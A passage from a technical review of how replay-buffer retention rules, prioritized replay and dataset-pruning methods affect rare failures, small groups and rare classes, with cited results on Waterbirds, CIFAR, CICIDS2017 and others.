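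Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term memory alongside a small FIFO buffer. The buffer ensured that the network still trained on everything new, and one of four rules determined what stayed in the long-term memory. They also tested the rules on moving between rooms in a grid and on recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, two digits at a time.

| Rule | What the memory keeps | Intersections | Grid | MNIST |
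|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Largest TD errors | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor | Fairly good |
| Reward | Largest total future rewards or penalties | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor | Not discussed |
| Random matching | A random sample of everything so far | Remembered | Best | Best |
| Coverage | Experiences with few close neighbours in memory | Remembered | Kept some earlier skill | Weaker than usual |

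Random matching gives each experience a random number on arrival and keeps the experiences with the highest numbers, which has the same effect as reservoir sampling. At the intersections, random matching and coverage both performed nearly as well as the network with unlimited memory.

Isele and Cosgun explain that selecting experiences by surprise did badly because surprising experiences are the ones the network has not learned. They may help it learn something new, but they are a poor record of what it already knows. Keeping the least surprising experiences also gave unfavourable results in exploratory tests. The reward rule had a different weakness, which was that it kept the moments with large rewards but not the moves that led up to them. A danger buffer that held only the crash would be of little use for the same reason.

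The MNIST result shows that keeping the most surprising examples doesn't always fail. This may be because a classifier's error compares its prediction with a fixed, correct label. A TD error compares two of the network's own estimates, so it can be large just because those estimates are still changing. Isele and Cosgun did not test this explanation.

Their most relevant experiment for rare failures trained the network on 2,000 experiences of the right turn and then 25,000 of the six-lane crossing. Random sampling would give the right turn about 7.4% of the places in memory. Coverage gave it more because right-turn experiences were unlike the rest, so the network remembered the right turn better. The two rules did about equally well on the six-lane crossing. Results for the right turn also varied more under random sampling, which the researchers attributed to chance in the selection.

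This is some evidence that a rule based on dissimilarity can protect an uncommon skill. But 7.4% is thousands of times more common than 20 records in a million, and the right turn was less frequent but no more dangerous. Coverage also favours all outliers, including useless ones such as faulty sensor readings. Isele and Cosgun ran only three trials of each condition. The collapse under surprise should still be taken seriously because it appeared in two different problems, but three trials are too few to rank coverage against random matching when their results were so close.

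### Surprise in streams of text

Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a language model when they compared seven retention rules in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* The model, BERT, read 575,000 training examples from five text-classification datasets, one dataset after another, and saw each example once. The memory could hold 10% of them. After training, average accuracy was 71.0% with reservoir sampling, 63.7% with a rule that kept the batches with the highest loss, and 60.9% with a surprise rule based on sudden changes in how uncertain the model was.

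The main cause was the timing of the scores. Each new dataset was unfamiliar to the model, so its examples had high loss and surprise, and they pushed out examples from earlier datasets. An ordinary product review from the latest task can therefore outrank a serious error from an old one. The model also badly forgot a dataset of Yahoo questions, even though both rules kept many examples from it. Araujo and colleagues suspected that these difficult examples were not representative of the task. The differences largely disappeared when the memory could hold half or more of the data, and they were small on question-answering tasks.

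Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, got better results from surprise by giving each task an equal quota. Within a task's quota, the program keeps the texts with the highest average surprise per token,

s = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it),

where T is the number of tokens. On a benchmark of 15 tasks, the language model T5 reached 72.1% accuracy with this rule and 69.1% with reservoir sampling.

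Much of that gain seems to come from the quotas. In another comparison, with room for 300 examples in memory, reservoir sampling reached 70.6%. Choosing examples at random at the end of each task, with equal quotas, reached 72.3%, and choosing the most surprising examples with the same quotas and timing reached 73.0%. With room for 150 examples, the random choice did slightly better than choosing the most surprising ones.

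The same researchers directly tested how the timing of scores affects accuracy. When the program updated an example's surprise score each time it replayed the example, accuracy on the 15 tasks was 71.4%, compared with 72.1% to 73.1% when scores stayed fixed. The gap is small, but it is consistent with updating leading the program to drop examples just because the model has practised them. Accuracy was only 61.2% when the program measured surprise on the label alone, which is a word or two long. Hazard and colleagues think that a few surprising classes filled the memory while others never got in, including some that the model classified badly.

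All these figures are averages over whole tasks, so they can't show what happened to rare failures. A quota for a whole task also doesn't reserve space for rare failures within that task.

### Drawing difficult records more often

Prioritized experience replay addresses disuse instead of deletion. It leaves the contents of the buffer alone and changes how often training draws each record. In the notation of *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of drawing record i is

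P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε.

The setting α ranges from 0, where every record is equally likely to be drawn, to 1, where a record's chance of being drawn is proportional to its priority. The small constant ε gives even a record with no error some chance of being drawn.

Suppose a buffer holds 999 ordinary records with priority 0.1 and one failure with priority 10. With α = 0, the program picks the failure in 0.1% of draws. With α = 0.5 that rises to about 1%, and with α = 1 to 9.1%. Once the network has learned the failure and its priority has dropped to 0.1, the program again picks it in 0.1% of draws, whatever the value of α.

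Frequent draws also distort what the network learns, so the method scales down each update by a weight proportional to

(1 / (N × P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of records in the buffer and β rises to 1 over the course of training. With α and β both at 1, the program draws the failure 100 times as often as an ordinary record but gives it a hundredth of the weight each time. On average, the failure then pulls on the network no harder than it would under uniform sampling. The network gets many small corrections from it instead of an occasional large one, which can make learning steadier, but the failure has no extra importance overall.

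Priorities can also go out of date. As Hafez, Immisch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Map-based experience replay*, the program stores the last TD error it computed for each record and normally recomputes it only when it draws that record again. In a buffer of a million records, with 32 draws per update, a record with a tenth of the average priority comes up about once in 312,500 updates when α is 1. If the network forgets the failure in the meantime, the priority stays low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the stale-priority problem. It recommends prioritized replay for rare events in drone networks, such as sudden congestion or a drone running out of power, but warns that a large TD error may also come from a noisy or corrupted record. Favouring recent records with low TD error instead can cause forgetting because older, valuable data drop out, according to *Integrating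 Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026).

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied prioritized replay to rare dangers and put severity into the score. Their simulated driving agent learns from a reward for good driving and a separate cost for endangering people. The cost uses the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, which depends on the speeds and masses involved. It also includes a term for the worst possible harm, however unlikely. For most of training the cost was close to zero, with occasional spikes that ordinary replay seldom drew. The priority of a record was

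p = ωᵣ × |δᵣ| + ω_c × |δ_c|,

where δᵣ is the TD error for the reward and δ_c the TD error for the cost. The larger error gets the larger weight, up to five-sixths.

Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They trained versions with and without prioritized replay under three limits on the total cost. One set of agents counted the risk to everyone on the road, and the other counted only the risk to their own car. The table gives the average risk to other road users.

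| Cost limit | Everyone's risk: with / without | Own risk only: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 / 0.165 | 0.099 / 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 / 0.139 | 0.157 / 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 / 0.134 | 0.119 / 0.176 |

Prioritized replay reduced the risk in five of the six comparisons, and by more than half in the best one. But the results varied a lot. In the best comparison, the standard deviations were 0.074 with prioritized replay and 0.135 without it. Li and Okhrin calculated risk with their own formula, not from injuries, and 75 scenes are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million. They did not compare buffer sizes, so their results are evidence about how often to draw dangerous moments, not about which ones to keep.

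The formula also uses the error in the predicted cost, δ_c, not the cost itself. A deadly situation may start with a very high priority, but once the network predicts its cost accurately, δ_c shrinks and the priority falls. To keep the priority high, a developer would have to include a term for harm that doesn't shrink as the network learns.

### Hard examples or easy ones

The experiments leave open when it makes sense to keep hard examples at all. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, answer this mathematically for a simple case. Each example is a list of normally distributed numbers with one of two labels, and a straight boundary separates the classes. The training labels come from a "generator" whose boundary may be tilted away from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the share of wrong labels is

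arccos(ρ) / π,

or about 14% when ρ is 0.9. A separate "oracle" decides which examples to keep. It treats examples close to its own boundary as hard and those far away as easy.

Suppose the oracle is nearly perfect, data are plentiful and the share of examples to keep is fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that keeping the hardest examples then gives the lowest test error if the labels are also nearly perfect, and that keeping the easiest is best if the labels are flawed. This is because examples near the boundary show most precisely where it lies, but a tilted generator also makes its labeling errors there.

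In simulations with 100 or 5,000 examples and with good or flawed labels, keeping every example was best in three of the four combinations. Keeping a small, hard subset was better only when there were 5,000 examples with good labels. The researchers found a similar shift on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when they used a model to label the images. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones did when it had trained on 1.2 million.

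A large dataset can contain very little about a particular failure. Dohmatob and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain others' results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Across all questions, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7%, against 50.2% for one trained on 114,000. On the hardest questions, a model trained on 1,000 examples scored 28.4%, against 47.9% for one trained on 114,000. These figures come from separate studies that used different sets of 1,000 examples, so they are not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that pruning can raise a model's average score while lowering its score on the hardest questions.

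The theory treats every mistake as equally bad, because its test error is the probability of a wrong label. If one way of pruning led to 100 mistakes per million cases, one of them fatal, and another led to 150 harmless ones, the first would have the lower test error. A developer who cares about severity would have to weight each mistake by its harm, and the theorem doesn't establish which examples are best to keep under that measure.

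"Hard" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for EL2N. A severe failure may occur on a clear-cut example far from the true boundary, such as a pedestrian in plain view whom the model confidently mistakes for a shadow. A perfect oracle would class that example as easy, so a rule that keeps only examples that are hard in this sense would discard it, but EL2N would rank it near the top for as long as the model kept getting it wrong.

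## What dataset pruning does to small groups

Pruning a dataset by informativeness scores can remove rare examples, but the effect on small groups varies with the score and the dataset. One score left whole classes without any examples, while others kept more of a small group than random selection would. The same score could help on one dataset and do harm on another. Researchers found these differences by measuring small groups separately, since a model can fail on an entire small group and still have high average accuracy.

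### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / test examples in g).

A group can be a whole class or part of one. A standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

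Suppose a model misclassifies every image of a waterbird on land and gets 98% of everything else right. If the test images have the same proportions as the training set, its average accuracy is 96.9%. A model that got 98% of every group right would do only 1.1 percentage points better on average, but its worst-group accuracy would be 98% instead of zero.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40% of Waterbirds. With a random 40%, average accuracy was 96.6% and worst-group accuracy was 58.2%. With the easiest 40%, as ranked by the error score EL2N, average accuracy was 95.2% and worst-group accuracy was 30.2%. A developer who checked only the average would have seen a 1.4-point drop and missed the 28-point drop in the worst group.

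Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has labelled in the test set. It is also noisy when those groups are small. If the worst group has 50 test examples, one more mistake lowers its accuracy by two percentage points.

### How a class can disappear

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared random pruning with five other methods on four image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Four of the five rank examples by a score, which is EL2N, gradient norm (GraNd), forgetting events or dynamic uncertainty, depending on the method. The fifth picks images that together cover the range of the dataset. Each class counted as a group. The classes start out equal or nearly equal in size, so a class could become small only through pruning.

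CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each, so an even cut to 10% would leave 50 per class. Dynamic uncertainty, a pruning method that favours examples whose predicted probability varies most during training, left some classes with no images. It still had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods on that dataset. A model can't learn to predict a class that is missing from its training data, but losing one class in 100 lowers average accuracy by at most one point.

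Pruning tended to cut most heavily from the classes on which a network trained on the full dataset was least accurate. This is probably because the pruning score ranks examples that a network never learns as low as easy ones, so a class with many unlearned examples loses most of its images.

EL2N, GraNd and forgetting counts pruned easier classes more heavily than harder ones. Worst-class accuracy seldom rose above that of the full dataset, and it could fall far below when little data was kept. With 80% of CIFAR-100 kept, worst-class accuracy under GraNd was 39.0%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset. With 30% kept, it was 12.3%, about half the 24.7% from random pruning.

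### Two classes on a line

Why would a rule that keeps more of the hard classes fail to help them? Vysogorets and colleagues explain it with an example in which every record is a single number. Records of a narrow class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Those of a wide class have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. There are equally many of each. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns everything below it to the narrow class and everything above it to the wide one. Its error rates are

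narrow class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)
wide class: Φ(t − 1),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

Training looks for the threshold with the fewest mistakes in total. That is the point between the means where the two bell curves cross, because a small move to either side would add more mistakes in one class than it removed in the other. The curves cross at about t = −0.17, which gives errors of

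Φ(−1.66) ≈ 4.8% and Φ(−1.17) ≈ 12.1%.

The worse-off class does best when the two errors are equal, so the threshold must be the same number of standard deviations from both means. At t = −1/3, it is 1.33 standard deviations from each, and both errors are Φ(−1.33) ≈ 9.1%. The average error rises slightly, from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

A developer can get ordinary training to choose this threshold by changing the mix of data. At −1/3 the narrow class's curve is twice as high as the wide one's, because it packs the same number of records into half the width. If the developer keeps one narrow record for every two wide ones, the curves cross exactly there. In general the best ratio is

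narrow records / wide records = σ(narrow) / σ(wide),

where σ is the standard deviation. Someone who starts with 200 records of each class and has room for 200 in total should keep about 67 narrow and 133 wide.

The choice within each class has to be random, though. Suppose the developer instead removes the most typical records, those within 0.5 of their class's mean. This deletes 68% of the narrow class and 38% of the wide one, leaving a ratio very close to the ideal 1 to 2. But the threshold stays at −0.17, because all the deleted records were far from that point and both curves are as high near it as before. The hard class therefore gains nothing from having the right share of the data.

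The same thing happened in the image experiments. When the researchers used GraNd or forgetting counts only to set how many examples to keep from each class, and chose the examples at random, worst-class accuracy was often higher than with the examples those scores had picked.

The argument depends on having plenty of data. One narrow record and two wide ones also satisfy the ratio, but a threshold fitted to only three records could fall almost anywhere.

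### Quotas based on error

Real classes don't have a single standard deviation that a developer can look up, so DRoP, which stands for distributionally robust pruning, uses each class's error rate instead:

1. Train a preliminary model on the full dataset. A tenth of the usual training time is enough.
2. Measure its error rate eₖ on held-out examples of each class k.
3. Give class k the quota dₖ = d × eₖ / ē, where dₖ is the share of the class to keep, d the share of the whole dataset to keep, and ē the average error, weighted by class size.
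4. If a quota exceeds 100%, keep the whole class and divide the surplus among the others.
5. Fill each quota at random.

For example, two classes might each have 1,000 examples, with error rates of 10% and 30%. If the developer keeps half of the data, the quotas are 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the developer keeps three-quarters, the harder class's quota would be 112.5%, so the developer keeps all 1,000 of its examples and 500 from the easier class.

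The table gives results with half of each dataset. The first figure is worst-class accuracy and the second is average accuracy, both in percent.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 84.8 / 92.8 | 35.8 / 70.0 | 17.8 / 61.6 |
| Random half | 80.1 / 89.6 | 30.1 / 64.8 | 10.0 / 53.6 |
| Half chosen by GraNd | 83.6 / 91.9 | 31.7 / 58.5 | 12.4 / 48.7 |
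| Half chosen by forgetting | 84.2 / 91.5 | 34.0 / 65.2 | 9.5 / 48.1 |
| Half chosen by DRoP | 85.9 / 89.5 | 45.3 / 63.7 | 20.0 / 51.3 |

On all three datasets, the worst class did better with half the data than with all of it. Average accuracy fell, but mostly because there was less data, since training on a random half lowered it nearly as much. The quotas helped less when GraNd chose the examples to fill them. On CIFAR-100, GraNd reached 30.1% with the quotas and 31.7% without them.

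*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026), a later comparison, both supports and complicates these results. It tested the same method, under the name MetriQ, on six datasets. The most unequal was iNaturalist, which has more than 600,000 images in 13 broad categories of living things, ranging from 381 images in the smallest category to 196,613 in the largest. With 10% of the data, MetriQ's error-based quotas gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.1%, close to the 69.7% for the full dataset. Two methods that drew a new random 10% in every epoch got less than 4%.

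On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, worst-class accuracy with the quotas was 0% even with half of the images, while the random methods stayed at about 20%, as high as with the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues had found that quotas improved worst-class accuracy on ImageNet, but they used a different network. The quotas fixed one subset, whereas the random methods redrew theirs and could eventually use any image. This may explain part of the random methods' advantage, but redrawing isn't possible for a developer who has deleted the rest of the data.

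RCAP, Hassan and colleagues' own method, also redraws its subset. It gives more of the subset to classes with a high total loss and recalculates each class's share every epoch. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on all six datasets. But it saves only computing time. The full dataset has to stay in storage, so RCAP doesn't help when a developer can keep only a limited number of records.

### Small groups inside a class

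Quotas by class don't protect waterbirds on land if the rule for choosing which waterbirds to keep favors those on water. Dharmasiri and colleagues at Princeton University and Meta studied this problem in ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. Each dataset contains a misleading clue that goes with the right answer in most training examples. A group is a combination of class and clue, such as waterbirds on land. The smallest group made up between 0.02% and 8.61% of the training data, depending on the dataset.

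The researchers scored every example in five ways. Three scores came from a model trained on the dataset: EL2N, the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and the number of forgetting events. The other two measured the example's distance from the centre of its class and from the centre of the nearest cluster, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces to represent an image or text. The researchers compared five selection policies: keeping the hardest examples, the easiest, those closest to the median score, a spread across 50 bands of difficulty, or a random choice. They first made the classes as equal in size as the data allowed, which prevented the loss of whole classes that had occurred under dynamic uncertainty.

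There is a theoretical reason to expect the hardest examples to include many from small groups. Networks tend to learn simple clues first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of very wide networks. Let α be the share of training examples in which the clue agrees with the label, βₛ the strength of the clue, and β_c the strength of the feature that really determines the label. If

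βₛ × (2α − 1) > β_c,

then for a while early in training, examples in which the clue agrees have an expected loss below log 2, and examples in which it conflicts have one above log 2. (That value, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of 50%.) With α at 95%, as in Waterbirds, the clue only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature.

A waterbird on land would then get a high difficulty score even if the bird looks ordinary, and a strange-looking waterbird on water might get a low one. So a score like EL2N can protect a small group without reliably measuring which birds are hard to recognise.

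The experimental results mostly match this prediction. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for six of the ten datasets after the researchers ranked the data by EL2N and kept 40% of it.

| Dataset and misleading clue | Smallest group | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: colour | 0.02% | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds: background | 1.17% | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
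| MetaShift, cats and dogs: indoors or outdoors | 8.61% | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments: mention of a religion, race or similar group | 4.73% | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences: negation words | 0.74% | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CelebA, hair colour: gender | 0.85% | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

Across the ten datasets, keeping the hardest 40% of examples did better than keeping a random 40% on six, tied on one and did worse on three. For EL2N at this budget, then, keeping hard examples helped small groups more often than it hurt them, contrary to the worry about informativeness scores. Keeping the easiest 40% reliably hurt small groups, and did better than random only on CelebA.

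CelebA is a real exception, but its results call for some caution. The models had to classify celebrities as blond or not, and most blond people in the dataset are women. Keeping the easiest examples raised worst-group accuracy to 79.0% but lowered the average to 88.0%, from 93.4% with random selection, so some of the gain came from sacrificing accuracy on other groups. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% with 10% of the data but only 58.9% with 40%. Four times as much data shouldn't make a model that much worse, so chance probably accounts for much of the gap between policies on this dataset.

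By contrast, the embedding scores barely separated small groups from large ones on the more realistic datasets. In one set of car photographs, 5% of the images conflict with the misleading clue. Ranking the images by their distance from the class centre identified the conflicting ones with an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random order. Pruning with such a score is less likely to remove a small group systematically, but it doesn't protect the group either.

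### Very small sets of hard examples

Hard examples lose their advantage when the budget is very small. With 5% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 31.9% for the hardest images and 44.7% for random ones. On MetaShift, it was 6.2% for the hardest and 55.4% for random. The share of data needed for the hardest examples to beat random ones ranged from about 10% on Waterbirds to about 40% on MetaShift.

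On CivilComments, a model trained on the hardest 10% of examples had an average accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 85.3% for a model trained on a random 10%. Guessing at random between the two possible labels would have scored about 50%, so the model had learned something close to the reverse of the right rule. This is probably because the hardest toxic comments look harmless and the hardest harmless ones look toxic, so a model trained only on them learns that friendly wording is a sign of toxicity.

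The hardest examples gave the most even mix of groups of any policy without access to group labels, so missing groups can't be the explanation. To separate the effect of group balance from that of example choice, Dharmasiri and colleagues built coresets with the same number of examples from each group, as far as the groups' sizes allowed, and varied only how they chose within a group. On Waterbirds and the car photographs, choosing the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy that was no better than choosing at random, and often worse. Even choosing the easiest examples tended to work better than choosing the hardest.

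The hardest images of waterbirds on land may include a bird half hidden behind a tree, one that is three pixels wide, and one with the wrong label. A model can memorise these without learning what a waterbird usually looks like. A large coreset also has enough ordinary images for the model to learn this, but a small one has no room for them. *Data Pruning* (2026) found a similar pattern for average performance. Under extreme pruning, the examples scored as least important were better training data than those scored as most important, and a random mixture was better than either.

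As a simple fix, Dharmasiri and colleagues left out the hardest 3% of examples and kept the hardest of the rest. The groups became slightly less balanced, but worst-group accuracy recovered in the cases where it had collapsed, which were Waterbirds and the car photographs with 2% or 5% of the data, and MetaShift with up to 10%. Choosing examples close to the median difficulty helped in the same cases, but with 10% of Waterbirds it gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 68.5% from simply keeping the hardest examples.

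A model may therefore learn nothing useful from a rare example unless the coreset also keeps ordinary examples around it. The researchers suggest that developers without group labels prefer hard examples only when the coreset is large enough for the resulting model to match one trained on a random coreset of the same size. Developers can check this with average accuracy alone.

### Rare attacks and rare diseases

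In the datasets so far, most mistakes would harm nobody. Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025), in *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data*, used three collections of network traffic, in which the rare classes are cyberattacks, and two of medical images. They argue that global rankings go wrong when difficulty clusters by class, and they measure how far it does so with a coefficient:

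δ = (H(M) − average of H(P_c)) / log₂ C.

P_c is the distribution of difficulty scores in class c, M is the unweighted average of those distributions, and C is the number of classes. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. δ ranges from 0, when every class has the same mix of easy and hard examples, to 1, when no classes overlap in difficulty. Suppose there are two classes and two levels of difficulty, and 90% of one class is easy but only 10% of the other is. M is then split evenly between easy and hard, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each class has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so δ is 0.53.

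Their remedy gives each class a quota proportional to its size, subject to a minimum. Within each class, the best version discards some of the hardest examples and then samples across the remaining range of difficulty. The table compares this version with the same selection rule without quotas, at the heaviest pruning tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | δ | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
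| UNSW-NB15, network attacks | 0.067 | 1.06 |
| DermaMNIST, skin lesions | 0.082 | 1.21 |
| CICIDS2017, network attacks | 0.114 | 3.51 |
| BloodMNIST, blood cells | 0.280 | 7.57 |
| CTU-13, infected computers | 0.489 | 5.01 |

The gains are larger where δ is larger, although there are only five datasets and the heaviest pruning differed among them. For the security datasets, recall (the share of attacks that the model catches) matters more than accuracy. When 99.9% of CICIDS2017 was removed, recall was 14.3 points higher with the quotas than without them. Removing 99% of CTU-13 lowered recall by 0.2 points with the quotas and by 4.1 points without them.

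CICIDS2017 also shows how a cut-off meant to remove bad data can remove an entire class. The dataset has about 2.8 million records, of which 652 are cross-site scripting attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. Tsai and colleagues discarded the hardest 1% of all records, about 28,000, and lost all 652 attacks. Discarding the hardest 1% of each class instead would have removed about seven of them. These attacks score as hard partly because they are rare, and the score alone doesn't separate them from the mislabelled records the cut-off is meant to remove.

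Proportional quotas aren't enough to preserve the rarest classes, which also need a guaranteed minimum. If a developer keeps 0.1% of CICIDS2017, or about 2,800 records, the proportional share for scripting attacks is 0.65 of a record, which rounds down to zero. Three other attack types, with 36, 21 and 11 records, also get nothing. A minimum of ten places for each of the dataset's 15 classes would reserve at most 150 places, about 5% of the budget, and keep ten of the 11 records in the smallest class.

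*Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for a minimum, and the clearest case of a difficulty score that favours common classes. In ShapeNet55, one collection of three-dimensional object models it uses, the largest class has 6,747 training examples and the smallest has 44. Larger classes tended to have higher EL2N scores, so keeping the hardest examples filled the coreset with common objects, the opposite of what happened with the waterbirds. Zhao and colleagues argue that EL2N reflects how often each class appeared in training, which makes the scores of rare and common classes hard to compare.

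When 550 of about 42,000 examples were kept, choosing the hardest by EL2N gave a mean class accuracy (the average over classes, each counted equally) of 19.5%. Balancing the classes and then choosing by EL2N raised it to 74.5%. Tsai and colleagues' proportional method reached 70.3%. DRoP reached 54.7%, and its overall accuracy, 45.5%, was the lowest of all the methods. Zhao and colleagues think DRoP's error estimates are unreliable on data this uneven.

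Their own method reserves part of the budget for a guaranteed minimum from every class and uses the rest for examples that together cover the variety of the dataset. Putting 40% of the budget into the minimum raised mean class accuracy from 68.4% to 74.9% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. They attribute this to models learning the most from the first few examples of a class. If the error from having too few examples is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, four examples halve it compared with one, and 16 cut it by three-quarters. Removing a few examples from a class with thousands changes very little.

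### Failures rarer than any tested group

Most groups in these experiments are much more common than a one-in-a-million failure, and none was chosen for how severe a harm it represented, so applying the results to rare, severe failures is an inference. The 20 failures in the earlier stream of a million records make up 0.002% of it. The smallest group in the Princeton experiments, 13 digits in an unusual colour, was ten times as common.

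Error-based quotas may not help much at that scale. Suppose someone has labelled the 20 failures as a class of their own, and a preliminary model gets all of them wrong but only 2% of everything else. A developer with room for 1,000 of the million records would calculate the quota

0.001 × 100% / 2% = 5%,

which is one record out of 20. That is 50 times better than the 0.02 that random selection would keep on average, but it still discards 19 of the 20. The developer would also need some failures outside the training set to measure the error in the first place, and with so few in existence every one used for measurement is one fewer to learn from. A guaranteed minimum of 20 places has neither problem, though it needs the same labels.

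Selecting records by difficulty carries a different risk. Early scoring might keep all 20 failures, but the hardest 1,000 records would be only 0.1% of the data, and the performance of models trained on coresets of hard examples collapsed even at 2% to 10%. A model trained only on those 1,000 records might be too poor to make use of the failures.

CICIDS2017 contains 11 records of Heartbleed, an attack that reads passwords and encryption keys out of a server's memory. These are about four in a million of its records, which makes them rarer than the 20 failures. Tsai and colleagues report recall for all attacks together, not for each type. If every attack record counts equally, a model that missed all 11 would lose only 0.002 percentage points of recall. Missing 11 of the dataset's 158,930 port scan records would lower recall by the same amount, although in a port scan the attacker is only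 looking for a way in.

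## Removing outliers and keeping typical examples

Some retention rules discard records that look unusual and fill the memory with ordinary ones, because an unusual record is often a mistake. Wrong labels and faulty sensor readings can outnumber rare failures by more than a thousand to one, and a network may make equally large errors on all three.

### Three rules that favour ordinary records

The small-loss rule keeps the examples on which a network has the lowest loss early in training. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before isolated ones, so an example with a wrong label usually has a high loss for longer. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted. In one version, Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to learn from.

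A single failure record usually has a high loss early on because little else in the data resembles it, so the rule discards it. Twenty similar records are more likely to be kept because the network trains on the same pattern 20 times in every pass through the data. But if the network hasn't learned the pattern by the first selection, the rule removes all 20 from training. Their loss then stays high, so later selections reject them too.

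Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods for handling wrong labels on seven medical datasets and found that unequal class sizes affected the performance of methods that select examples, a group that includes Co-teaching. Rare examples and wrong labels can have similar losses, and *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) reports a large overlap between the two. According to *CARE* (2026), using one cut-off for every class removes correct examples from rare classes and keeps wrong labels in common classes when the model is confident in those labels.

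Another rule keeps the examples nearest to the centre of their class, which is the average of the class's embeddings. Suppose a class has 10,000 records, and 20 of them are similar failures at a distance of 10 from the centre of the rest. They pull the class centre towards them by only

10 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.02.

The 20 failures are still 9.98 away from the centre, so the rule discards them all, just as it would discard a single failure. If the failures have their own class, the centre lies among them and the rule keeps the most typical ones. If a class has only one record, the centre is that record, so it always looks typical, even if its label is wrong.

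Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, proposed measuring this distance separately within each class instead of using loss. They tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% label noise, a correct example was closer to the centre than a mislabelled one in about 95% of comparisons for classes with more than 100 images, and in 83% for classes with fewer than 20. With 50% noise, the figures were 92% and 74%. Chance would give 50%, so distance helps identify mislabelled examples even in rare classes, but it is least reliable there, where deleting a correct example does the most harm.

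The third rule removes near-duplicates and keeps one representative of each group. A failure that occurs once always survives this step because no other record is close to it, while a cluster of 20 similar failures shrinks to one record. Whether this makes the cluster more likely to be represented in the final buffer depends on how repetitive the ordinary records are. Suppose the earlier stream of a million records shrinks to 100,000, and reservoir sampling then keeps 1,000. The cluster's representative has a 1% chance of being kept, compared with a 2% chance of keeping at least one of the 20 if no duplicates had been removed. If the stream shrinks to 10,000 records, the representative's chance rises to 10%. Removing duplicates makes no difference to the cluster's chance if the stream shrinks to 50,000, because the average record then has as many copies as the failure.

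Removing duplicates also erases the record that the failure happened 20 times, unless the program stores a count with the example it keeps. Without that count, an outlier filter applied afterwards would treat the failure as an isolated case.

### Why isolated examples can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to keep isolated examples:

1. A class contains many subtypes. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting.
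2. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples contains many subtypes only once.
3. A model often can't work out the right answer for a rare subtype from the other data.
4. To get such a subtype right, it has to memorise the one example it has. This means that it gives the right label after training on that example but probably wouldn't without it.
5. Some of these single examples belong to subtypes with a frequency of about 1 in n, which are likely to come up again. Others belong to subtypes so rare that they will hardly ever return. One occurrence can't show which is which.
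6. A model must therefore memorise the useless single examples as well, or lose accuracy on the useful ones.

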